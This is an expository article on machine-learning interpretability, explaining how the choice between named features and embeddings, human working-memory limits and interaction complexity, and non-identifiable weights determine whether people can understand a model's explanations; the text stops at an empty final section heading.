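# Cognitive limits on explanations: how the choice of features decides whether people can understand a model

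## Models, features and explanations

An explanation of a machine-learning model describes how the model gets from its input to its output in a way that a person can follow. People ask for one when a good test score does not settle what they want to know. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The estimate was right on past records because asthma patients had received more aggressive treatment, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have taken that treatment away from them. Examining how the model used asthma could reveal this problem, which accuracy on past records could not.

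An explanation can describe a model correctly in every detail and still not help people understand it, because it has too many parts or because the parts mean nothing to them. Whether this happens depends largely on the choice of features, which are the quantities the explanation refers to.

### The basic terms

A model is a mathematical function from inputs to outputs. During training, a computer adjusts the function's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. A feature is a quantity that the model takes as input or computes internally, such as a patient's age, a word count or the brightness of a pixel.

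The simplest model in wide use is the linear model. It has one weight for each feature, multiplies every feature's value by its weight, and adds the results to a constant, the bias:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives an example with a bias of 7 and weights of −2.5, −1.2 and 1.4. If the three features are 4, −10 and 5, the weighted terms are −10, 12 and 7, and adding them to the bias gives a score of 16. Logistic regression, the linear model for yes-or-no questions, then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. A neural network chains together many weighted sums with non-linear steps between them.

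A weight is harder to interpret than it looks. Its sign gives the direction of a feature's contribution and its size gives the strength, but both depend on which other features are in the model, because the weight describes what the feature contributes while the others stay fixed. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

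Some inputs are hard to describe in a few numbers. For these, a model often learns an embedding, which is a list of numbers that stands for a word, an image or some other item. Google gives the example of a model that takes tree species as an input. Earth has about 73,000 tree species, so the straightforward way to enter "baobab" is a list of 73,000 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1. An embedding layer replaces that list with, say, 12 numbers for each species. Training sets those numbers to whatever values help the model predict. Nobody chooses the third number to represent height or drought tolerance, and it usually doesn't match any property that people have a name for.

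### One prediction written in two ways

A small medical example shows what difference this makes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), picture a doctor with a model that has just predicted flu for a patient. Their method, LIME, returns a short list from the patient's record: sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor knows what flu looks like, and can compare the list with that knowledge before deciding whether to trust the prediction. With weights invented here for illustration, the list might amount to this sum:

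0.30 (baseline) + 0.35 (sneeze) + 0.25 (headache) − 0.10 (no fatigue) = 0.80

The model need not contain any such sum, because LIME gets the list by fitting a surrogate model, a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single input. The model also need not have "sneeze" among its features. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish the features that a model uses from the interpretable representation, which describes the input in components that a person recognises. For a text, the components might be the words in it, even if the model uses word embeddings.

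Now suppose that the model first turns the whole record into an embedding and then applies a linear model to the coordinates. Let there be 300 of them, a common choice for word embeddings according to *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018). The same prediction then reads:

0.30 + 0.004 − 0.011 + 0.007 + … (300 terms after the baseline) = 0.80

The seventeenth term is the seventeenth weight times the seventeenth coordinate. If the doctor asks what the seventeenth coordinate represents, they can only be told its value.

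Medical researchers build models this way. In *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025), Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues wrote patients' records as plain lists of entries (pulse 121, systolic blood pressure 148, a chest X-ray), used a language model to turn each list into an embedding, and trained logistic regression on the coordinates. They tested this on 15 tasks, including predicting a long hospital stay and a new diagnosis of pancreatic cancer. They measured how often the model ranked a patient who had the outcome above one who did not, where guessing gives 0.5. The embeddings averaged 0.769, level with a specialised model trained on 2.57 million patient records. *FoMoH* (2025), an evaluation of models for health records, also compares its candidates using logistic regression over fixed embeddings.

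Embeddings are attractive because they are convenient and accurate, though they are not always more accurate than named features. On the same 15 tasks, a tree-based model that used counts of named medical codes scored 0.777, and the difference between it and the embeddings was well inside the margin of error. On a second collection of records, from the UK Biobank, the embeddings scored higher, at 0.751 to 0.708. However, *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that while embeddings of scans, radiology reports and laboratory results can support predictions of later disease, the individual markers of disease stay entangled in them and are hard to isolate.

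### Fidelity and simulatability

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. By this standard, the 300-term sum is the better of the two flu explanations because it is the calculation the model performs, while the list of three symptoms is an approximation. Ribeiro and colleagues require only that such a list be locally faithful, meaning that it matches the model's behavior for inputs close to the one being explained.

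Local fidelity is a property of an explanation of one prediction, such as why the model gave a particular patient 0.80 today. An explanation of the whole model has to hold for every patient, including infants and transplant recipients, and is much harder to keep short. The textbook chapter *Scope of Interpretability* gives an example from house prices. Across a whole city, the price of a flat may depend on its size in a complicated way, but the price of one flat of 100 square metres may change almost linearly if its size varies by up to 10 square metres in either direction. This simpler explanation does not apply to the rest of the city. A feature that matters a great deal across all patients may also play no part in one patient's prediction, and the reverse also happens.

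Simulatability is how well a person can work out a model's output from its input and the explanation. Under Lipton's strict version, a person must be able to step through every calculation in a reasonable time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies his definition by capping the depth of the decision trees it compares. Other studies test people directly. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), survey respondents answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and the score was the share of correct answers.

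Suppose someone asks the doctor what the model would have predicted for the same patient without the headache. The doctor can get an answer, 0.55, from the short list in seconds, and it is right to the extent that the list is faithful. The doctor cannot get an answer from the long sum, even though it is perfectly faithful to the model. Its 300 multiplications can be checked with a calculator, but no term represents the headache, and removing the headache from the record would change an unknown number of coordinates by unknown amounts.

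### Too many parts, or parts without meaning

The 300-term sum has two things wrong with it at once, which makes them easy to confuse. Varying the flu example separates them.

| | Parts that mean something to the reader | Parts that mean nothing to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| **Few parts** | sneeze +0.35, headache +0.25, no fatigue −0.10 | x₃ +0.35, x₁₂ +0.25, x₄₀ −0.10 |
| **Many parts** | 400 entries from the record, each with its name and a small weight | 300 embedding coordinates, each with a small weight |

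The numbers in the top row are identical and only the labels differ. A reader can add up the right-hand version just as fast but will learn nothing about the patient from it. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) uses "x12" as its stock example of an unreadable feature, in an imagined model of a car's top speed where x12 predicts well but tells the user nothing. The paper also counts the output of principal component analysis as unreadable, unless a note lists the inputs that went into it. The technique combines many features into a few mixtures, so it can replace a long list of named quantities with a few that have no names.

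The lower left cell also has a real example. Zytek and colleagues worked with social workers who screen reports of possible child abuse using a risk score from 1 to 20. The score came from a linear model with more than 400 hand-made features, including demographic information, criminal history and earlier referrals. Some features were less clear to the screeners than their makers had hoped, and the number of features was a separate difficulty. The researchers describe an overload of data and suggest combining the separate counts of physical, sexual and emotional abuse referrals into one total.

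The common claim that linear models are easy to interpret therefore holds only when a model has few enough features and people can understand them. Google's glossary calls most linear regression models "highly interpretable" because one need only look at the weights. Lipton objects that a linear model with very many features is no longer simulatable, and that one with heavily engineered features loses decomposability, which requires each input, weight and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise write that no user can reasonably be expected to comprehend a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if every weight can be inspected, and that the features themselves may be ones that no user understands.

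*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) does not treat the two properties as separable, since it counts a model as simulatable only if it is already decomposable. That would disqualify the three-term sum over x₃, x₁₂ and x₄₀, but the disagreement is over how to use the word "simulatable". Under either definition, cutting the embedding sum from 300 terms to three would leave the doctor with three unknown quantities, and giving each of the 400 entries a plain name would leave the social worker with 400 things to read. The doctor needs an interpretable representation, while the social worker needs sparsity (in a linear model, few non-zero weights) or some sensible way of grouping the parts.

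### Five readers

"Meaning" in the table always depends on the reader. This was already a problem with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that reasoned with hand-written rules and could print out every step they took. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) report in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that developers often found these printouts too complex to interpret, and that end users could make little of them because specialists in the subject did not recognise the reasoning.

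Preece and colleagues sort the people who want explanations into developers, theorists, ethicists and users, according to what they want an explanation for. Users are a very broad group. In their example of an insurance company that prices policies with an AI tool, users include the employee who operates the tool, the director and the customer who is refused. Zytek and colleagues therefore divide users into people who make decisions with a model's help and people affected by those decisions, which makes five groups in all.

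The developer builds and tests the model and wants to find its faults. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a data set in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the answer. If the ID number appeared at the top of the flu list, it would be the most useful item there for a developer, even though it has no medical meaning. The researcher (a "theorist" in both papers) wants to know how models of this type work, and may well prefer the 300 coordinates because the model computes with them. The ethicist asks whether the model is fair and who answers for it; this group includes lawyers, journalists, policymakers and some computer scientists. The decision maker, in this case the doctor, needs an explanation that helps them decide whether to act on the prediction. The affected person is the patient, who may want to understand or dispute the result and often has no training in medicine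 or machine learning. "Headache" is equally useful to the doctor and the patient, while "haematocrit 24%" is useful only to the doctor.

One explanation will rarely suit all five groups. Ribeiro and colleagues expect that machine-learning practitioners could read a small Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, while laypeople would be more comfortable with a few weighted features. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds regulators and auditors, whose demand for formal and thorough documentation can conflict with end users' desire for simplicity. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews that, in practice, explanations of single predictions went mostly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to audit models before release. Various obstacles kept organisations from showing them to end users or the people affected by the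 decisions.

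## How much information a reader can work with

Researchers who argue for short explanations often cite the psychology of memory. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, write of users' limited "perception budget", and Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, infer that explanations should respect some kind of capacity limit. Both papers cite *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* by the psychologist George Miller (1956), which is about how well people judge single sensations and repeat back lists. Those tasks are quite different from understanding an explanation.

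### Seven items or four

Miller discussed two limits and thought it a mistake to treat them as one. The limit on judgment concerns telling sensations apart. In one experiment, listeners heard tones one at a time and identified each by a number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. At best, they could reliably sort tones into about six classes. The figure was about five for loudness and about four for the saltiness of water. This limit matters for explanations that show weights as shades of a colour. People could distinguish only about five levels of brightness, compared with 10 to 15 positions of a pointer along a line, so a reader will probably get finer information from a mark on a scale than from a shade seen by itself.

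The limit on immediate memory is the number of items a person can repeat after hearing them once. Miller had expected memory to hold a fixed amount of information, measured in bits. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, a decimal digit about 3.3, and a word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 about 10. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, or 23 bits, so if Miller's expectation were right, they should manage only two or three words but 23 binary digits, which carry one bit each. They actually managed about five words and only about nine binary digits. The number of items mattered far more than the amount of information in each.

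Miller suspected that the sevens in his data were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence" rather than a constant of the human mind. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that there is a real limit, but that it is lower than seven and people get round it in the usual memory test. They silently repeat the list, which psychologists call rehearsal, and combine items into groups. Someone who recalls eight items may have rehearsed five and held only the other three in attention.

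Experimenters can block rehearsal by making people repeat an irrelevant word while the list is presented, and can hinder grouping by showing more items at once than people can organise. Cowan reviewed many such experiments and found that the average fell to between three and five items, with individuals ranging from two to six. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a later article by Cowan, also gives a range of three to five for young adults and specifies that the items must be meaningful.

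Not all psychologists accept this account. Cowan lists seven opposing views, including that memory fades with time and has no fixed limit on the number of items, that words and images have separate limits, and that each task has its own limit, so no single figure applies to all of them. When designing explanations, the exact figure matters less than what counts as one item.

### Chunks and expertise

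Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA. Most people can't comfortably remember nine letters after hearing them once. Someone who notices the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA can recover all nine letters by remembering three names, but someone who has never heard of the agencies still has to remember each letter separately.

Miller called such a group a chunk. Cowan defines it as a collection of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use at the time. What counts as a chunk therefore depends on what the reader already knows, so the same line of text can contain three chunks for one person and nine for another.

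People can also learn new chunks. Miller describes a method for remembering binary digits by replacing every group of three with a single digit from 0 to 7. The 18 digits 101 000 100 111 001 110 then become the six digits 504716. The psychologist Sidney Smith practiced methods like this one until he could repeat about 40 binary digits without error. He also taught them to 20 volunteers, who studied for five or ten minutes. All of them improved, but by less than their memory for ordinary digits would predict, apparently because they were still working out one group when the next arrived. Readers may have the same difficulty with an explanation that defines a new term and then relies on it, since the term saves effort only once they have learned it.

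The embedding sum in the flu example had too many parts, and the parts had no meaning. Chunking also connects these two faults. Cowan excludes nonsense words from his estimates because people may store each one as several sounds. By the same reasoning, "x₁₂" or "coordinate 17" may take up more of a reader's memory than "headache". If so, using meaningless parts has the same effect as making the list longer.

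The classic evidence on experts comes from chess. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a master, a weaker but experienced player and a beginner positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. The players looked at each position for five seconds, then rebuilt it from memory. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the experienced player eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

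The chess master's memory was no better in general. He recognised familiar groups, such as a chain of pawns or a piece and its defender, and Chase and Simon suggest that he held a label for each group and retrieved the details from long-term memory. This worked less well with unfamiliar material. Some positions came from weaker players' games or were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained that they looked unreasonable. His score rose from 62% to 81% when he saw positions from master games with no exchange under way.

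The study had only three players, but its main result agrees with earlier experiments by Adriaan de Groot, in which masters replaced 23 or 24 of 25 pieces. Later research suggests the original theory underestimated experts. In *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996), Gobet and Simon showed players up to five boards in a row, for five seconds each, and strong players recalled more pieces than the theory predicted. Gobet and Simon proposed that experts also store much larger patterns, called templates, each of which counts as a single chunk.

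Doctors may have a similar advantage with medical explanations. A haematologist who sees low haemoglobin, low ferritin and small red cells in a list will think of iron deficiency, while the patient sees three unrelated results. But the comparison with random chess boards suggests a limit. An explanation that lists features by the size of their weights may separate findings that belong together, and the specialist would have to regroup them. This is only an analogy, because the chess experiments didn't test how people read a model's output.

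### Holding items and relating them

Remembering four things is easier than working out how they depend on one another. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the complexity of the relations a person must consider. Earlier accounts had counted items.

Suppose a flu model calculates a score by adding a bias and the weights of whichever of ten symptoms a patient has. There are 1,024 possible combinations of symptoms, but the ten weights and the bias are enough to calculate the score for any of them. If headache has a weight of 0.25, it adds 0.25 to the score of every patient who has one, whatever their other symptoms. A reader can go through the list one weight at a time and only has to remember the running total, or can write it down.

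Now suppose that headache adds 0.25 when the patient also has a fever and only 0.05 when there is no fever. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of one feature depends on another. Its size is the difference between the two effects:

0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20

In a three-way interaction, that difference itself depends on a third feature. It might be 0.20 in adults but only 0.02 in children, because in children headache adds 0.12 with a fever and 0.10 without:

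(0.25 − 0.05) − (0.12 − 0.10) = 0.18

In a four-way interaction, the 0.18 changes again, perhaps depending on whether the patient had a flu vaccine. Four yes-or-no features have 16 combinations, and if they interact fully, the model needs a separate number for each. Headache can then have eight different effects, one for each combination of the other three features, so no single line in a list can give its effect.

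In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and his colleagues tested how many interacting variables people can follow. The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading this kind of data. They looked at bar charts of invented results on everyday topics and chose the wording that described each chart correctly. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Further variables then changed the preference again.

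The experimenters kept the amount of reading similar between easier and harder problems. They compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that used the same number of bars and a similar amount of text, and they compared one four-way interaction with a pair of three-way interactions in the same way. They also worded the problems to encourage participants to treat the basic difference, such as the preference for fresh cake, as a single unit.

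Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way interactions. The researchers concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process. Since the participants were experienced at reading data, there is little reason to expect the general public to do better.

This limit applies only to variables that a person must consider together, so an explanation can have more than four features. A reader can consider the ten symptoms in the additive list one at a time. Even with a four-way interaction, the explanation for one patient can be simple. If the patient is a vaccinated adult with a fever, the other three features are fixed, so headache has a single effect, which an explanation of that prediction can state. But the reader can't use that explanation to work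 out what would happen if both the headache and the fever went away.

Additive explanations may also be easy to read because they leave out interactions. Ribeiro and colleagues used word weights to explain why a neural network rated the sentence "This is not bad" as positive. The explanation gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although only their combination made the sentence positive. A reader who took the weight for "bad" literally could conclude that the model treats it as a positive word.

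People who face more variables than they can relate to one another may simplify the problem without realising it. In a University of Queensland announcement (2005), Halford warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a version of the task that leaves out some aspects, and may make the wrong decision as a result. He expected the problem to be worst under time pressure and in unusual circumstances.

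### From memory span to the length of an explanation

Readers can look back at a written explanation, unlike a list read aloud once. Cowan excludes experiments in which the display remains visible during recall, because people can then fill their memory, use what is in it and fill it again. The limit of four chunks therefore describes how much a reader can hold between one look and the next, not how many lines an explanation can have.

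In a second task, Chase and Simon had the players copy a chess position that stayed in view beside them. All of them, even the master, looked at the position, placed a few pieces in quick succession and looked again. They said it was more comfortable to glance often than to remember much. At least part of the burden of a longer explanation is the time and effort of going back to it.

Rereading helps most when the parts are independent. A person who forgets the sixth weight in a list can look it up without going back over the other nine. Rereading should help less with interactions, because the reader has to consider several quantities at once, and Halford's participants were interpreting charts rather than recalling a list. Mental arithmetic also uses capacity. Cowan excludes tasks in which people must store intermediate results alongside the original items, because both draw on the same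 capacity. Someone who adds up ten weights in their head has less capacity left to judge whether the weights make sense.

The amount people will read varies enormously. Ribeiro and colleagues repeat a contrast from a 2014 paper by Alex Freitas, in which users in one case found 41 rules overwhelming, while another user patiently analysed 29,050. Neither case measured understanding. The second user certainly did not hold all 29,050 rules in mind, and a person may check thousands of rules individually without being able to say what the whole set will do with a new input. The contrast is still strong evidence against any universal maximum, whether seven rules or 41. Setting a limit for a particular kind of explanation requires experiments that vary its length and test how well readers understand it.

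Readers also differ in working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time. In *Working memory and the need for explainable AI* (2025), Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues tested whether people with more working memory feel a greater need for explanations. Their 215 participants memorised the positions of three to six numbers on a grid of nine boxes. They then read short stories about AI systems that detected skin cancer, set the price of car insurance or chose posts for a social media feed, and rated from 0 to 10 how important it was to understand each system's decisions.

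Working memory was not significantly related to the ratings in any of the three stories. People considered explanations more important for skin cancer and insurance than for social media, though the effect was small. The participants never had to read an explanation, so the experiment did not test whether better working memory helps people understand one. Liebherr and colleagues also cite research on automation in which people with lower working memory trusted the automatic system more. One proposed reason is that they had to rely on it more. If the same is true of AI, the people who find explanations hardest to check may also be the most likely to accept the AI's decisions.

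### Simple and selective explanations

People also have preferences about explanations, separate from their ability to follow them. According to Lage and colleagues, research by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that people prefer explanations that are both simple and highly probable. Lage and colleagues add that human explanations usually appeal to causes and to what would have happened if something had been different. Tim Miller's 2019 review of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people usually give only one or two of an event's many causes.

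These findings support short explanations because people prefer them, whereas memory research supports them because people can hold only so much in mind. A doctor might be able to read 40 clinical findings and still want only the two that made the difference. However, this preference is poor evidence of understanding, because a reader may be just as satisfied with a short explanation that misrepresents the model. Lage and colleagues, drawing on Daniel Kahneman's work, mention that a larger explanation might even help by pushing people to think more slowly and carefully.

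Giving only some of the reasons for a prediction does the most harm when it leaves out the one the reader needed to see. Suppose the pneumonia model predicted a low risk of death for a patient with asthma, and the explanation mentioned only the patient's youth and normal blood pressure. Both reasons could be true, and most doctors would find them sensible, but the doctors would not learn that the model had also lowered the predicted risk because of the asthma.

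## Why embeddings and thousands of weights do not explain a prediction

A linear model's score is a weighted sum, and anyone with access to the model can look up every weight. The weights don't explain a prediction if the inputs are the coordinates of an embedding, because the contribution of each coordinate is then largely arbitrary. If the inputs are thousands of words, readers can tell what each weight refers to, but they can't take in all of them.

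### Rotating an embedding

Consider a model with two embedding coordinates and no bias. One patient's embedding is x = (2, 1) and the weights are w = (1, 3), so the score is

2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 2 + 3 = 5

The first coordinate contributes 2 and the second contributes 3. Now draw x and w as arrows on graph paper and turn both of them 45 degrees anticlockwise. An arrow that pointed to (a, b) then points to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), which gives

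x′ = (1/√2, 3/√2) ≈ (0.71, 2.12)

w′ = (−2/√2, 4/√2) ≈ (−1.41, 2.83)

The two contributions are now (1/√2) × (−2/√2) = −1 and (3/√2) × (4/√2) = 6. The score is still 5, but the first coordinate now lowers it instead of raising it, and the second now contributes more than the whole score.

The same thing happens with any number of coordinates. Let Q be the matrix that performs the rotation, and let Qᵀ be the matrix that reverses it. Turning something and then turning it back changes nothing, so QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The new score is therefore

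(Qw)ᵀ(Qx) = wᵀQᵀQx = wᵀx

which is the old score. If the same Q rotates every patient's embedding, every patient keeps the same score, and in logistic regression the same probability. No test of the model's predictions could distinguish the two versions.

In this example, rotating by other angles can give the first coordinate any contribution from about −1.04 to 6.04, and the two contributions still add up to 5. At one angle, the first coordinate contributes 5 and the second contributes nothing. Stretching and skewing the coordinates as well, with matching changes to the weights, can make the contributions any two numbers that add up to 5.

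*Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (Papageorgiou, 2026) proves the rotation result for models that learn a separate embedding for each categorical input, such as a tree's species. It concludes that people should interpret such a model through its predictive performance and the relationships it captures, not through its coordinate values. The proof also implies that rotating the 12 coordinates for "baobab" changes each coordinate's contribution but not their total, so an explanation can report a single contribution for the species. This doesn't help the doctor in the flu example, whose model turns the whole record into one embedding, because the total is then just the score minus the bias.

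Training does not uniquely determine the coordinates in a word embedding. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) examines three common methods: latent semantic analysis, word2vec and GloVe. Each method learns two tables of numbers, one for words and one for the contexts in which they occur, and its training objective depends only on their product. Any invertible linear transformation of the word table therefore fits equally well if the context table undergoes the reverse transformation. With 300 coordinates per word, such a transformation has 90,000 adjustable numbers.

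Training starts from random values, so an embedding's orientation is partly a matter of chance. *Word Embeddings* (2020), a study of how stable these representations are, notes that each training run produces a space with a random orientation. Comparing a word's coordinates between runs is therefore meaningless. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Zobnin, 2017) reports that a retrained model generally differs from the original by something close to a rotation. If a hospital retrained its embedding on the same records, coordinate 17 could become a mixture of all the old coordinates, even though the predictions had hardly changed.

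The embedding as a whole still contains information. Rotation preserves distances and angles, so two patients with similar embeddings remain similar. Editing the record also has the same effect on the score after rotation. If deleting "headache" lowers the score by 0.25, it does so in every rotated version of the model. An explanation can therefore describe the effects of words even when the model uses embeddings.

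### When coordinates have a preferred direction

The rotation argument applies only if nothing else in the model or its training depends on the individual coordinates. An L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the quantity that training minimises, is a common exception. For the weights (1, 3) the penalty is 4, but after the 45-degree rotation it is 1.41 + 2.83 = 4.24, so training with an L1 penalty distinguishes between the two versions. An L2 penalty uses the sum of the squared weights, which is 10 in both cases and stays the same under any rotation.

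L1 penalties tend to set some weights to exactly zero, which shortens an explanation but does not make the remaining coordinates meaningful. If training could rotate the embedding freely, the smallest possible L1 penalty in this example would be √10, or about 3.16, with all the weight on a single coordinate. That coordinate would be a rescaled copy of the score, so the doctor would learn nothing from an explanation that gave it as the only reason for the prediction.

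Neural networks also have a preferred direction wherever they apply a non-linear function to each coordinate separately. ReLU, the most familiar of these functions, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating that back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). An engineer therefore can't rotate the inputs to a ReLU without changing what the network computes. The coordinates at that point matter to the calculation, though they may still have no meaning for a person.

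Carrington and colleagues show that adding a few conditions, such as requiring the columns of one table to be at right angles and ordering them by size, removes the ambiguity by leaving only one solution. They call this choice mathematically natural, but they don't claim that its coordinates correspond to anything a person would recognise.

### Ten thousand weights

A bag-of-words model has one feature for each word in its vocabulary. In the simplest version, the feature is 1 if the word occurs in the document and 0 if it doesn't, and word order doesn't matter. Each feature has an obvious meaning, and the weight on "refund" is the amount that word adds to the score.

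Suppose that such a model picks out urgent complaints and has 10,000 non-zero weights. A natural way to summarise it is to list the ten largest. Let each of those have an absolute size of 1 and each of the other 9,990 an absolute size of 0.02. The numbers are invented, but they favour the list, since each listed weight is 50 times as large as any other. The listed weights add up to 10 and the rest to 199.8, so the list covers

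10 / (10 + 199.8) ≈ 4.8%

of the total weight. To cover half, each listed weight would have to be 999 times as large as each of the others.

Dropping the small weights from the model would make the list complete, but it could reduce accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that no short additive model can judge the sentiment of a sentence accurately enough, simply because the vocabulary is so large. People can express approval or annoyance in thousands of ways, and most of the words they use are rare.

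A single prediction from a bag-of-words model is easier to read than the whole model. A 200-word complaint contains at most 200 different words, so at most 2% of the 10,000 weights affect its score. The others are multiplied by zero. In an embedding, nearly all of the 300 coordinates are usually non-zero for every input, so nearly all of them can affect each prediction. The same problem arises in a bag-of-words model if the modeller subtracts each word's average from its feature, a common step in preparing data. Absent words then no longer have a value of zero, so all 10,000 weights can affect the score.

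Suppose the complaint has 200 different words, including three from the top-ten list that each add 1 to the score. Each of the other 197 words adds or subtracts 0.02. A list of the ten largest contributions to this prediction would cover 3.14 of the total absolute contribution of 6.94, or 45%. This is far better than 4.8%, but whether it is good enough depends on the signs of the small weights.

If those signs were as random as coin tosses, the 197 small contributions would mostly cancel, typically leaving a remainder of about 0.28, and the three strong words would account for nearly all of the score. If the small weights were all negative, they would add up to −3.94 and the score would be −0.94. The list would then show three strong reasons to treat the complaint as urgent, even though the model had classified it as not urgent. Real documents will usually fall between these extremes. A final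 line such as "190 other words: −3.80" would show readers how much the list leaves out.

### Overlapping features

Even a weight on a named feature may not have a definite value. Suppose that a nurse and a doctor each record whether a patient has a fever, and that in the training data their entries always agree. The two features then have the same value x, and together they contribute

w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x

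The data can determine only the sum w₁ + w₂. If the sum is 0.30, all of the following versions make identical predictions for every patient in the training data:

| | Weight on nurse's entry | Weight on doctor's entry | Contribution if both record a fever | Contribution if only the nurse does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Version B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
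| Version C | 1.30 | −1.00 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

A reader of Version A would conclude that the doctor's entry doesn't matter. A reader of Version C would conclude that a fever recorded by the doctor is evidence against flu. Both conclusions reflect how the weight happened to be divided, not how fever relates to flu. But the division matters when the entries disagree. The last column shows that a patient whose doctor forgot to record the fever would get a different contribution in each version.

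Adding a penalty on the weights partly determines which version training produces. An L2 penalty is lowest when the weight is divided equally, as in Version B. An L1 penalty rules out Version C, but it is 0.30 for both A and B, so the choice between them may depend on details of the training software. Lipton considers it an advantage of linear models that their training provably converges to a unique solution, but with duplicate features this holds for the weights only if the training includes something like an L2 penalty.

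Features are rarely exact duplicates, but many nearly always agree. "Hong" and "Kong" usually appear in the same documents, and haemoglobin and haematocrit rise and fall together in most patients. The data then determine the sum of the two weights well, but give little information about how it is divided between the features. If two features agree in 99% of records, only the other 1% can show how to divide the weight, so a slightly different sample could give a quite different division.

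A list of the ten features with the largest weights can omit something the model relies on heavily. If the record contains eight versions of fever, for example, each might have too small a weight to make the list. Adding up the weights of closely related features produces a more stable number and gives the reader one item instead of eight.

### Linear models and compact neural networks

Lipton argues that no type of model is intrinsically interpretable, not even linear models, sets of rules or decision trees. A linear model with enough features, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. This follows from his strict definition of simulatability, which requires that a person be able to work through the model step by step.

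A small network with five inputs, three internal units and one output has 22 adjustable numbers, counting the biases. A person with a calculator could work out its prediction with 18 multiplications, some additions and three simple non-linear steps. The complaints model has 10,000 weights, which would take hours just to read.

However, Lipton notes that simulatability may need to be split into two measures, the size of the model and the computation required for one prediction. His example is the decision tree. A tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can contain 1,023 questions, but any one patient answers only ten. Similarly, the linear complaints model has 10,000 weights but needs at most 200 additions per complaint. The network is far simpler in size, but the gap in computation is much narrower, and for a complaint of 15 words the linear model requires less work.

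A person could also calculate the network's output correctly for many patients without understanding the calculation well enough to say how a fever affects the score in general. The network's five inputs can all interact, and Halford's experienced participants did no better than chance when interpreting five-way interactions.

The strongest defence of the linear model is that each weight can be read on its own. Ribeiro and colleagues include the weight of a specific feature among the parts of a model that people can meaningfully inspect. To find out how a linear model of pneumonia risk treats asthma, an auditor can look up one number. The answer applies to every patient because the model has no interactions between features. In the small network, the effect of a single number depends on which internal units are active, and therefore on the patient's other features. Lipton draws a similar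 contrast between linear models and saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. Changing a single pixel may produce a very different map, while a linear model describes relationships that hold for all inputs.

According to Lipton, the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. One of the features is the applicant's debt ratio, which people can improve by asking for higher credit limits while spending as much as before. An auditor can see from the weights on that feature how much this would raise an applicant's score, even though it makes the applicant no more likely to repay a loan.

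The defence depends on two conditions. First, the feature has to mean something, so the defence fails completely for embeddings, where the auditor has no coordinate for asthma to look up. Ribeiro and colleagues write that an interpretable model trained on such features "is still uninterpretable". Second, the feature can't have close substitutes. A weight of zero on asthma would not prove that the model ignores asthma if the record also lists an inhaler prescription. When both conditions hold, a large linear model is a good source of answers to specific questions, even though nobody can understand the whole model. The auditor must still know which question to ask, and in the pneumonia case, someone had to think of asthma.

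Linear models may also have to give up meaningful features to match the accuracy of neural networks. Neural networks often work directly on raw or lightly processed data, while linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform as well. Lipton cites his work with colleagues on clinical measurements over time, in which linear models could approach a neural network's accuracy only with features that were harder to explain.

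### Making word embeddings readable

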